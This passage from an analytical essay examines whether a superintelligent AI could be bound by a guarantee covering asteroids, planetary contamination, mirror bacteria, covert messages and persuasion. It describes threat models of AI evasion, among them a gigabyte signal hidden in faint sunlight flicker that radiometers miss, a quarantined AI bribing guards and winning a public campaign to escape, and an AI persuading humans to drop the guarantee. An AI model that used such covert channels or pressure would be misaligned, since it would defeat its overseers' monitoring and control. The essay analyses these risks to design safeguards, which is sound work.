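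The guarantee would therefore need a rule about conduct as well as limits on what reaches the Earth. The rule could forbid the AI to change the orbit of any body that might come near the Earth unless humans had agreed in advance and could track the result. It could also require the AI to prevent impacts whatever their cause, so humans would not have to prove someone had aimed an asteroid. Humans would still need their own catalogue of such bodies and their own means of deflecting them, because the AI might fail to act and nobody could undo an impact.

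## Spacecraft contamination and mirror bacteria

An asteroid does harm roughly in proportion to its mass, but a living thing can multiply after it arrives. A typical bacterium weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms. Thousands of tonnes of cosmic dust fall on the Earth every year, and 5,000 tonnes of it would weigh as much as 5 × 10²¹ bacteria. A cap on arriving mass that was high enough to allow the dust would also allow many dangerous microbes.

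If a population doubles every T days, a starting mass m grows to a mass M in

T × log₂(M / m) days.

The table assumes one doubling a day. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes in a laboratory, while many in soil take weeks or longer.

| What arrives | Starting mass | Time to reach 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| One bacterium | 10⁻¹⁵ kg | 70 days |
| A million bacteria | 10⁻⁹ kg | 50 days |
| A gram of bacteria | 10⁻³ kg | 30 days |
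| A tonne of bacteria | 1,000 kg | 10 days |

A tonne of bacteria has a billion billion times the mass of a single bacterium, yet it reaches the same total only two months sooner. No wild population grows this fast for long, because growth stops when food runs out or when predators eat the bacteria as fast as they divide. The population size at which this happens doesn't depend on how many bacteria arrived, so a tighter cap on mass would delay the harm without reducing it.

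The number of microbes that arrive affects whether a population gets started, because most microbes that land in an unfamiliar environment die. If each has a chance p of founding a lasting population, then N of them have a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a billion, 300,000 microbes have a 0.03 per cent chance, but if p is one in ten, ten microbes have a 65 per cent chance. Limiting the number of microbes is therefore a reasonable defence against those carried by accident, but a poor one against an organism that somebody designed to thrive on Earth.

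### Planetary protection

Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires governments to avoid the "harmful contamination" of other worlds and "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" caused by extraterrestrial matter. The article limits harm rather than the quantity of material transferred, and it gives no test for deciding when a change is adverse.

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, provides practical guidelines for applying the article. COSPAR (2026) describes its policy as a voluntary standard without legal force. The policy sorts missions into five categories.

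| Category | Missions | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| I | To bodies of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as Mercury | Documents and a check on where rocket parts will go |
| II | To bodies of interest where harmful contamination is unlikely, such as Venus and the Moon | Fuller documents, and a list of organic materials for Moon landings |
| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and most icy worlds | Cleanrooms and a limit on the chance of an accidental crash |
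| IV | Landers on the same bodies | Limits on microbes carried |
| V | Any mission bringing samples back | Full containment, or nothing extra if scientists agree the source is lifeless |

Because Mercury is in Category I, the policy would hardly hinder an AI that wanted to dismantle the planet or bring pieces of it to Earth.

Most of the policy protects the search for life elsewhere from microbes that leave the Earth. A Mars lander that isn't looking for life may carry at most 500,000 bacterial spores, which are hardy dormant cells. At the bacterial mass used above, they would weigh half a microgram in total. No more than 300,000 may be on the lander's surfaces, at an average of at most 300 per square metre. If the lander is looking for living things, or entering a region where microbes might grow, the surface limit falls from 300,000 to 30. Engineers may instead clean only the critical parts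 to that standard.

Engineers estimate the figure of 30 spores by counting spores before sterilising the lander, then assuming that the treatment leaves at most one in 10,000. For the initial count, technicians heat a sample to 80°C for 15 minutes, spread it on one kind of nutrient jelly and count what grows in three days. This misses microbes that need different food or die in the heating. The method is good enough for comparing one spacecraft with another, but if a guarantee relied on it, anything that failed to grow on the jelly would get through.

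Other limits in the policy are probabilities. For an icy world, the chance that a mission introduces a living microbe somewhere warm enough for it to grow must stay below 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 years. Humans can't measure such a probability after the fact, so they would have to trust the calculation of whoever built the spacecraft. Small allowances also add up, so ten thousand missions that each used the full allowance would have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one contamination. A promise to keep the Earth habitable could not have an end date, but this policy's protection lapses after 50 years for Mars and 1,000 for icy worlds, because its purpose is to keep them pristine while scientists explore.

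COSPAR's strictest rules cover samples from places that might harbour life, such as Mars. The returning spacecraft must not crash, and its crew or operators must seal in or sterilise everything that has touched Martian material. Laboratories then test the samples for life and hazards, or sterilise them, before releasing any part. If the container may have failed during the return and nobody can sterilise the contents, the spacecraft must stay away from the Earth and the Moon. The policy treats the two as one environment so that people can travel freely between them, so in effect it already draws a spatial border around them.

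Scientists answer six questions to decide whether samples from asteroids, comets and icy worlds need containment. They ask whether the body always lacked liquid water, usable energy or enough organic matter, whether heat or radiation has since sterilised it, and whether equivalent material already falls to Earth naturally. One clear yes is enough to waive containment. A yes to the last question is reassuring because a few more grams of something that has been falling for billions of years, such as cosmic dust, are unlikely to matter. This reasoning is sound for natural material, but all six questions concern the body's natural history, so a sample from a dry, sterile asteroid would pass even if an AI had recently left an organism there.

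COSPAR approved the current version of its planetary protection policy in November 2025 and published it in January 2026. The main change is a common policy for icy worlds, such as Jupiter's moon Europa and the dwarf planet Ceres, including the first guidance on bringing samples back from them. Missions there now fall into Category III or IV unless the team can justify a lower category. The trigger for concern has changed from liquid water to a temperature above −28°C, because no known Earth organism can multiply below that temperature. This threshold is sensible for microbes leaving Earth, but an unfamiliar organism might have different limits.

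### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed parts, with few exceptions. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one, and existing life could not evolve into one, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse all these molecules at once.

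In December 2024, 38 scientists argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, though some of them had long hoped to do so. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that living things recognise and attack one another largely through molecules that fit together, and that the reversed molecules of mirror bacteria often wouldn't fit. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system clears them. It might respond only weakly to mirror bacteria, which could then multiply unchecked. Animals and plants seem to have similar weaknesses.

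The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them. Mirror bacteria would have difficulty using some common foods, but other nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think enough of these exist for mirror bacteria to grow in many environments. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

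They don't trust containment either, because laboratories have accidents, and an organism designed to depend on an artificial nutrient could lose that dependence through evolution or deliberate modification. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could treat the world's forests and oceans.

The World Health Organization took up the warning in February 2026. Its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) repeats the estimate that the ability to create mirror bacteria is at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, gives a range of 10 to 30 years. A superintelligence could presumably create them sooner.

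The warning is based on reasoning and on experiments with individual mirror molecules, and some specialists consider this weak evidence. At a Washington workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one speaker said that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat is missing, and another said that natural barriers might limit progress towards a self-replicating mirror organism. Participants didn't know whether mirror cells could compete for food in the wild, whether predators would eat them, or how quickly an immune system would respond.

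These doubts make the worst outcome less certain, but the most direct way to settle them would be to build the organism. Building it would also bring little benefit, because although mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, chemists can produce them without living cells. McCarty and Moorhouse conclude in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* that although the risks are uncertain, it is best not to find out. That seems right, and few people in the field now disagree. The synthetic biologist John Glass told *Nature* that "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror cells would be a bad thing (quoted in Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of Mirror Life*).

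There is more disagreement about where mirror-life research should stop. Adamala and colleagues want to prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, but they oppose new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules. According to WHO, some scientists would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. *Mirror life* (2025), a British government advice note, cautions that banning the whole field could end useful research on medicines and materials. A rule that covers only the finished organism may come too late, as it may for a sunshade under construction.

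Official bodies have mostly supported the warning. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations in September 2025, and a Chinese arms control association and the American Nuclear Threat Initiative jointly called for international frameworks in February 2026 (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026, *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*). The UN Scientific Advisory Board said in March that guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible. None of these statements is binding, but the response has been much quicker than the original recognition of the problem. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* traces the concern to a 1992 article in *Science*, so 32 years passed before anyone examined the risk thoroughly.

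### Finding an organism that standard tests miss

Environmental sequencing is the broadest available method for discovering unexpected microbes. Laboratories collect DNA from soil, seawater, air or sewage, copy it, read it and compare it with known sequences. This can reveal species that nobody has grown. But the enzymes that copy and read DNA work only on its right-handed form, according to the National Academies proceedings, so a laboratory could miss mirror DNA in its sample. Experts at a British government meeting in January 2025 concluded that current health surveillance could not detect mirror life.

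MacKenzie and colleagues propose using light to detect mirror cells. Some fluorescent dyes, once attached to a molecule such as DNA, give off light whose waves twist to the left or right depending on the molecule's handedness. A microscope that measured the twist could in principle pick out a single mirror cell. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that the researchers have not run any tests but could begin safely with ordinary cells. They would need several dyes at once to avoid false alarms, because ordinary life contains some reversed molecules. For example, the membranes of archaea, a group of single-celled organisms, have the opposite handedness to those of bacteria.

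Even a perfect test could detect mirror bacteria only in a sample that contained them. A litre of seawater contains roughly a billion bacteria, and a machine that checked 1,000 a second would need more than 11 days to check them all. The whole Earth has around 10³⁰ microbes. If one in a billion were a mirror cell, there would be 10²¹ mirror cells, weighing about 1,000 tonnes. A single cell would reach that number after about 70 doublings, and after only 20 more, one in every thousand microbes would be a mirror cell. If humans knew where the mirror cells had arrived, they could find them much earlier by sampling nearby.

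Biologists have described mirror bacteria in advance, but an organism with some other chemistry, or a self-copying microscopic machine, might not respond to any of these tests. *Polarimetry in Planetary Sciences and Astronomy* (2026) suggests a more general sign of life, a strong excess of molecules of one handedness, since chemistry without life makes both forms in roughly equal amounts. That could work well on another planet, but on Earth ordinary life produces such an excess almost everywhere.

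Humans could also compare the results of different detection methods, as scientists do with satellite and ocean records of the Earth's heat. If a microscope showed many more cells in a sample than sequencing could account for, the difference would be worth investigating, though it would usually have an ordinary cause, such as cells that did not break open in the laboratory.

### Banning entry, inspecting arrivals or protecting outcomes

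Under a spatial border, any foreign object inside is a breach. This rule makes more sense for matter than for light because detection is so weak. A civilisation with the rest of the solar system to build in has little need to land anything on the Earth, so it would lose almost nothing under a ban.

The ban could not cover all matter, because dust and meteorites will keep falling. It would have to cover whatever the AI had made, altered or set in motion. Humans would then struggle to tell whether the AI was responsible for anything small enough to pass for dust, because they cannot track single grains the way they track spacecraft. A strict ban would also keep out medicines and other useful goods. It would need a rule for human expeditions too, because COSPAR accepts that a crew on Mars cannot do everything inside sealed systems and might bring something back to Earth.

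Quarantine and inspection would allow that traffic, but inspectors need a test for danger. COSPAR concedes that no universal test for biological hazards may be credible until scientists have evidence from the sample itself. Waiting for symptoms is not reliable either. The Apollo 11 astronauts spent 21 days in quarantine in 1969. In that time, one cell that doubled daily would have become two million cells, weighing two micrograms in total, and might not have made anyone ill. The recovery team had also opened the capsule's hatch at sea before the astronauts entered quarantine.

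Sterilising everything that arrives is safer than testing it. Heat destroys mirror-image proteins as well as ordinary ones, so humans wouldn't have to recognise an organism to kill it. They could import rock, metal and some chemicals this way, but not seeds, animals or people. A self-copying machine might survive the heat.

The guarantee could instead protect an outcome, such as the health of ecosystems. This would cover organisms that nobody had imagined, and humans could gather the evidence themselves from fish catches, crop yields, bird counts and disease records. But the evidence might come too late. A fungus that spreads through the amphibian trade had been killing frogs for decades before scientists identified it in 1998, and it has contributed to the decline of about 500 species. Farming, fishing and climate change also damage ecosystems, so finding the cause of any damage would be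 as hard as finding the cause of a change in global temperature. If the guarantee required the AI to repair the damage, it might well do so with another new organism that humans could not evaluate.

An outcome clause would be more useful as an alarm. Under such a clause, an unexplained die-off could entitle humans to stop all traffic from outside until they found the cause.

### Organisms made on Earth with outside help

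Someone on Earth could also build a dangerous organism. It would never cross the border or pass through quarantine, and Article IX would not obviously apply, because the organism would not be extraterrestrial matter. The builders might want a profitable drug or a weapon, and the AI might contribute only money, advice or a design sent by radio.

Adamala and colleagues want anyone who attempts to make mirror bacteria to face several difficult, expensive and slow steps. Those steps might not hinder builders much if a superintelligence helped them. Adamala and colleagues also suggest that governments monitor purchases of mirror DNA components. This might be more effective against such builders because they would still need materials, although a superintelligence might find a way to avoid using the monitored ones.

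The guarantee could forbid the AI from helping with any self-replicating organism or machine that humans had not approved, and treat a breach as if the AI had sent it. The Outer Space Treaty similarly makes governments responsible for what their private companies do in space. But governments can license and supervise those companies, whereas humans would have to discover the AI's help afterward, possibly from people with reason to hide it.

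## Messages that carry almost no energy

An AI could influence the Earth without sending any matter at all, because information needs hardly any energy. Suppose a receiver needs ten detected photons of visible light for each bit. One such photon carries about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so a gigabyte, or eight billion bits, arrives with

8 × 10⁹ × 10 × 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸ joules.

The energy a one-square-metre telescope needs to receive the gigabyte message is what full sunlight delivers to that area in about 20 trillionths of a second, or the bright star Vega in about a second. An energy limit low enough to exclude the message would also exclude starlight. An AI would need only about one kilowatt-hour to light the whole disc of the Earth strongly enough for every telescope of that size to receive the message.

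The stricter limits discussed earlier would not stop these messages. A satellite no brighter than magnitude 7, the limit the International Astronomical Union recommends, could deliver a gigabyte to such a telescope in about 12 minutes. The treaty limits on radio power allow satellite broadband.

### A signal hidden in sunlight

An AI could also put a message into the sunlight it must let through under the guarantee. Visible sunlight brings about 1.5 × 10²¹ photons a second to each square metre. Photons arrive at random, so any count varies by about its square root. In a millionth of a second, a detector of one square metre would catch 1.5 × 10¹⁵ photons, give or take 4 × 10⁷. If shutters between the Sun and the Earth dimmed the light by one part in a million, the detector would catch 1.5 × 10⁹ fewer photons, a drop nearly 40 times the random variation. The light could therefore carry one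 bit every millionth of a second, and a gigabyte would take a little over two hours to send.

This flicker is a thousand times smaller than the 0.1 per cent tolerance suggested for total sunlight, and a radiometer that averages over many seconds would miss it. Turbulent air makes sunlight flicker much more strongly, but mostly more slowly, so a fast detector could separate the two. A guarantee could also limit fast flicker, but the AI could then send messages through the light's polarisation or slight differences between wavelengths, and a well-encrypted signal looks like noise.

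Unlike a microbe, a hidden signal does nothing until somebody builds a receiver and decodes it. That protects humans from accidents, but not from a sender who wants to be understood. *Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) describes a blind test in which one author wrote a 75-kilobit message and the other deciphered it accurately without a separate key. At ten photons per bit, the message would need less than a trillionth of a joule. The two scientists' similar training made their task easier than decoding a message from real aliens would be, but a superintelligence that humans had built would already know human languages.

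### Reading a message from a more capable sender

Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that nobody could certify a complex message from space as harmless. People can print a simple picture or plain text and study it on paper, so it could do harm only through its meaning, such as a threat that causes panic. A larger message needs a computer. If it arrives compressed, for example, the instructions for unpacking it are a program with billions of steps, which nobody could follow by hand.

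Inspecting the program first would not be enough. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that no general method can determine whether any given program will ever behave in a particular way. Humans can prove some properties of programs written to be checked, but a hostile sender has no reason to write one.

One option is to quarantine the message by running it on an isolated computer. Hippke and Learned imagine a computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it, and a message that turns out to contain an AI. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for ten per cent more computing power. Later it makes an offer to a guard whose daughter is dying. News leaks, and people campaign for the AI's release on religious or ethical grounds. Hippke and Learned conclude that if the chance of escape is above zero in every period, the AI will eventually get out.

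If the chance of escape were 1 per cent each year, the chance of at least one escape would reach 50 per cent after 69 years. If humans switched the machine off after five years, that chance would stay below 5 per cent. The argument is therefore stronger against permanent quarantine than against a short experiment.

The other option is to destroy the message unread. This forfeits any help it contained, and it works only if few people have a copy. Humans could not suppress a repeating signal that amateurs could receive. *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (2017) describes scientists and members of the public working together openly on a mock alien message, and a real one would surely attract many more people.

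Despite their title, Hippke and Learned strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. That is reasonable when the sender is unknown and possibly friendly, but less so when it is an AI that has promised to stay out of the reserve and would gain if humans released it from the promise. A better reply to their argument is that humans could accept only content they can check with simple tools. A short program can verify a mathematical proof however clever its author, and astronomers can look for an asteroid where the AI says it will be. These checks would still leave the AI free to choose which true things to tell them.

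### How far conversation with AI changes beliefs

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well today's AI persuades people, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, practised beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

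| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It answered in less than a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Persuasion correlated closely with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

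Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, where people could donate to charity from a £1 bonus, the AI increased donations by 21 pence on average and professional canvassers increased them by 7 pence, but neither effect carried over to a new donation four and a half months later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversation with an AI made people more than ten percentage points more likely to sign real petitions, but the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most.

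AI can also persuade people of things that are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, an AI arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and one arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. A later correction brought the misled participants' belief below its starting level. In another experiment, telling the AI to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in false belief to 4.6 points but left the debunking almost as strong.

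Banning two-way conversation would not remove this influence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single written message, so the message alone had about two thirds of the conversation's effect. *Just the Facts* (Costello and Pennycook, 2026) found that one message tailored to the reader still reduced conspiracy beliefs, as did an AI that disclosed its aim.

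The best evidence that these results overstate the danger comes from a field experiment. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their answers to a yes-or-no question had moved by about one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. Kalla points out that chatbots cannot force anyone to have such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence that the strong effects in studies have carried over to the real world. Both are good reasons not to extrapolate the laboratory results to the world's population, though Kalla's chatbot may have had little effect only because the topic rarely came up.

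None of these experiments tested a superintelligence, so they give only a rough minimum for what one could do in a short text exchange with strangers. If persuasion depends mainly on the amount of information, human reading speed would limit even a superintelligence, and nothing in the results suggests that a clever phrase could control anyone. But the experiments mostly report average changes, and an AI might need only one person with access to the right machine. If one in a thousand people with that access would follow a message's instructions, sending it to a thousand of them would give a 63 per cent chance of reaching at least one who would. An open channel could also last for generations.

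### Defining interference as a flow of information

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A guarantee might forbid only manipulation, and some AI researchers have looked for a mathematical definition of interference that could support such a rule. They start from the Markov blanket, which *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) explains is the set of variables through which a system and its surroundings affect each other. A person's blanket includes the senses and the muscles.

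The AI researcher Andrew Critch built on this idea in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, published in 2022. Critch divides the world into the inside of a living system (V), the part of its boundary that takes in perceptions (P), the part that carries out actions (A) and the environment (E). Infiltration is influence from the environment that bypasses the senses:

infiltration at time t = I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ).

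I is conditional mutual information. It measures, in bits, how much knowing the environment's current state would help predict the system's inside and actions a moment later, if you already knew its current inside, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration is the reverse, a leak from the inside that bypasses the system's actions, as mind-reading would.

If a woman sees a coin land, the result is already among her perceptions, so knowing the environment adds no information and infiltration is zero. If an implant writes the result straight into her brain, infiltration is one bit. A ban on infiltration would therefore forbid tampering with brains but allow a lie that she reads on a screen, because the lie enters through her eyes and counts as zero, however persuasive it is. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* objected similarly that blocking the side channels does not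 help much if an attacker can use the main one. The commenter also thought that humans surrounded by a superintelligence might have to go "completely blind" for a very long time.

Whether a signal hidden in sunlight counts as infiltration also depends on where humans draw the boundary. It does not count if all light reaching the Earth is treated as humanity's perception, but if only what arrives through an official receiving station is treated that way, the signal becomes infiltration as soon as it influences someone. The second definition is closer to what a guarantee needs, but it also counts starlight as infiltration, along with the infrared glow that would reveal a swarm of collectors. Humans need to see that glow to check the AI's other promises. They also could not calculate infiltration themselves, because the formula requires the complete state of the environment, including the AI.

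People sometimes want outside influence. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, David Dalrymple (davidad) gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon remove a tumour. An overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the surgery. In a remark quoted in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, Dalrymple also accepts that a system based on boundaries could probably prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but not from cancer, which grows inside the boundary. He agrees that it would need separate rules for things like clean air and water, which a flux budget could supply.

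Dalrymple hopes to solve this with a boundary protocol, a procedure by which people can open their own boundaries. Critch illustrates the idea with two single-celled organisms that exchange DNA. Neither violates the other if each opens up according to its own way of making decisions. Dalrymple did not see how to complete the mathematics, but the idea gives sensible answers in simple cases, such as allowing a treatment that a patient has requested and forbidding a hidden signal. Humans could agree in advance to receive warnings, including a warning about an asteroid nobody had asked about.

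Consent is less reliable once messages start arriving. Costello and colleagues found that participants' trust in AI rose when it was misleading them, slightly more than when it was debunking. An AI could use the first permitted messages to persuade people to permit more, so humans would do better to settle the rules of consent before any contact.

### Broadcasts across national borders

Governments faced a version of this problem once radio let them address one another's citizens directly. The League of Nations' *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1937), concluded in September 1936, restricts the content of broadcasts. Each government promises to stop broadcasts from its territory that incite people elsewhere to disturb internal order or security, and to ensure that its stations do not incite war. It must also stop statements that would harm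 international understanding and that the broadcaster knows, or ought to know, are incorrect. If incorrect statements are broadcast anyway, it must ensure that they are promptly corrected.

Costello and colleagues' results suggest that rules on accuracy and correction can work. Such rules would not stop an AI from misleading people with a selection of true facts, and "internal order" is vague enough for a government to use against its critics. The convention also relies on the sender to police itself. Germany and Japan are not among the 28 countries it names, and Italy and Hungary withheld their signatures, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936).

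The UN General Assembly's *Principles Governing the Use by States of Artificial Earth Satellites* (1982) call for the receiving country's permission instead. A country that plans to broadcast television by satellite directly to another should notify it, consult it on request, and begin only on the basis of an agreement. Their first paragraph endorses both state sovereignty and everyone's right to seek, receive and impart information, but does not settle which should prevail when a government refuses a broadcast that its citizens want to watch.

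*Das Satellitendirektfernsehen und die Vereinten Nationen* (1984) records that that conflict divided the Assembly, which adopted the principles against the votes of Western states. In an article written in the early 1980s, Jakhu set out the case that regulation was needed because information already flowed mainly from developed countries to developing ones, and unregulated satellite television would make the imbalance far worse. The objection to prior consent is that it gives every government a veto over what its people may learn.

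A superintelligence would strengthen both concerns. The flow of information would be even more one-sided, and a government that controlled the only channel could keep a cure to itself and would be the first target for persuasion. The principles also make a dangerous exception by leaving "unavoidable overspill" of a satellite's signal to the technical rules on radio. An AI could describe a great deal of stray light as unavoidable.

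### Closing the channel or leaving it open

A ban on all messages would cut humans off from help, warnings and the means to negotiate. Several of the protections discussed earlier, such as advance notice of a new shade or a demand to restore the previous conditions, require communication. An AI that saw an uncatalogued asteroid approaching could not warn anyone under such a ban. An open channel would allow these messages but leave the AI's influence unlimited, so the AI might never need to break the guarantee because it could persuade humans to give it up.

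A narrow channel, limited in bits instead of watts, might be a workable compromise. An asteroid's orbit and position can be described with seven numbers, or 350 bits at 50 bits each, so an allowance of 1,000 bits a day would be ample for a warning. This limit would slow persuasion but not prevent it. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's side of a typical conversation ran to about 1,800 words, which would take three weeks to arrive if compressed to roughly 20,000 bits. A false threat to blow up the Sun, one of Hippke and Learned's examples, would fit into a single day's allowance.

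Humans could count the bits in an official channel but not those hidden in sunlight, so they would also need rules for themselves. They could publish every message, have several groups study it separately, and ban anyone from running code that arrived with it. They could also require a delay before any change to the guarantee takes effect. The fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 suggests that a year's delay would remove much of a single conversation's influence, provided the AI could not raise the subject again in the meantime.
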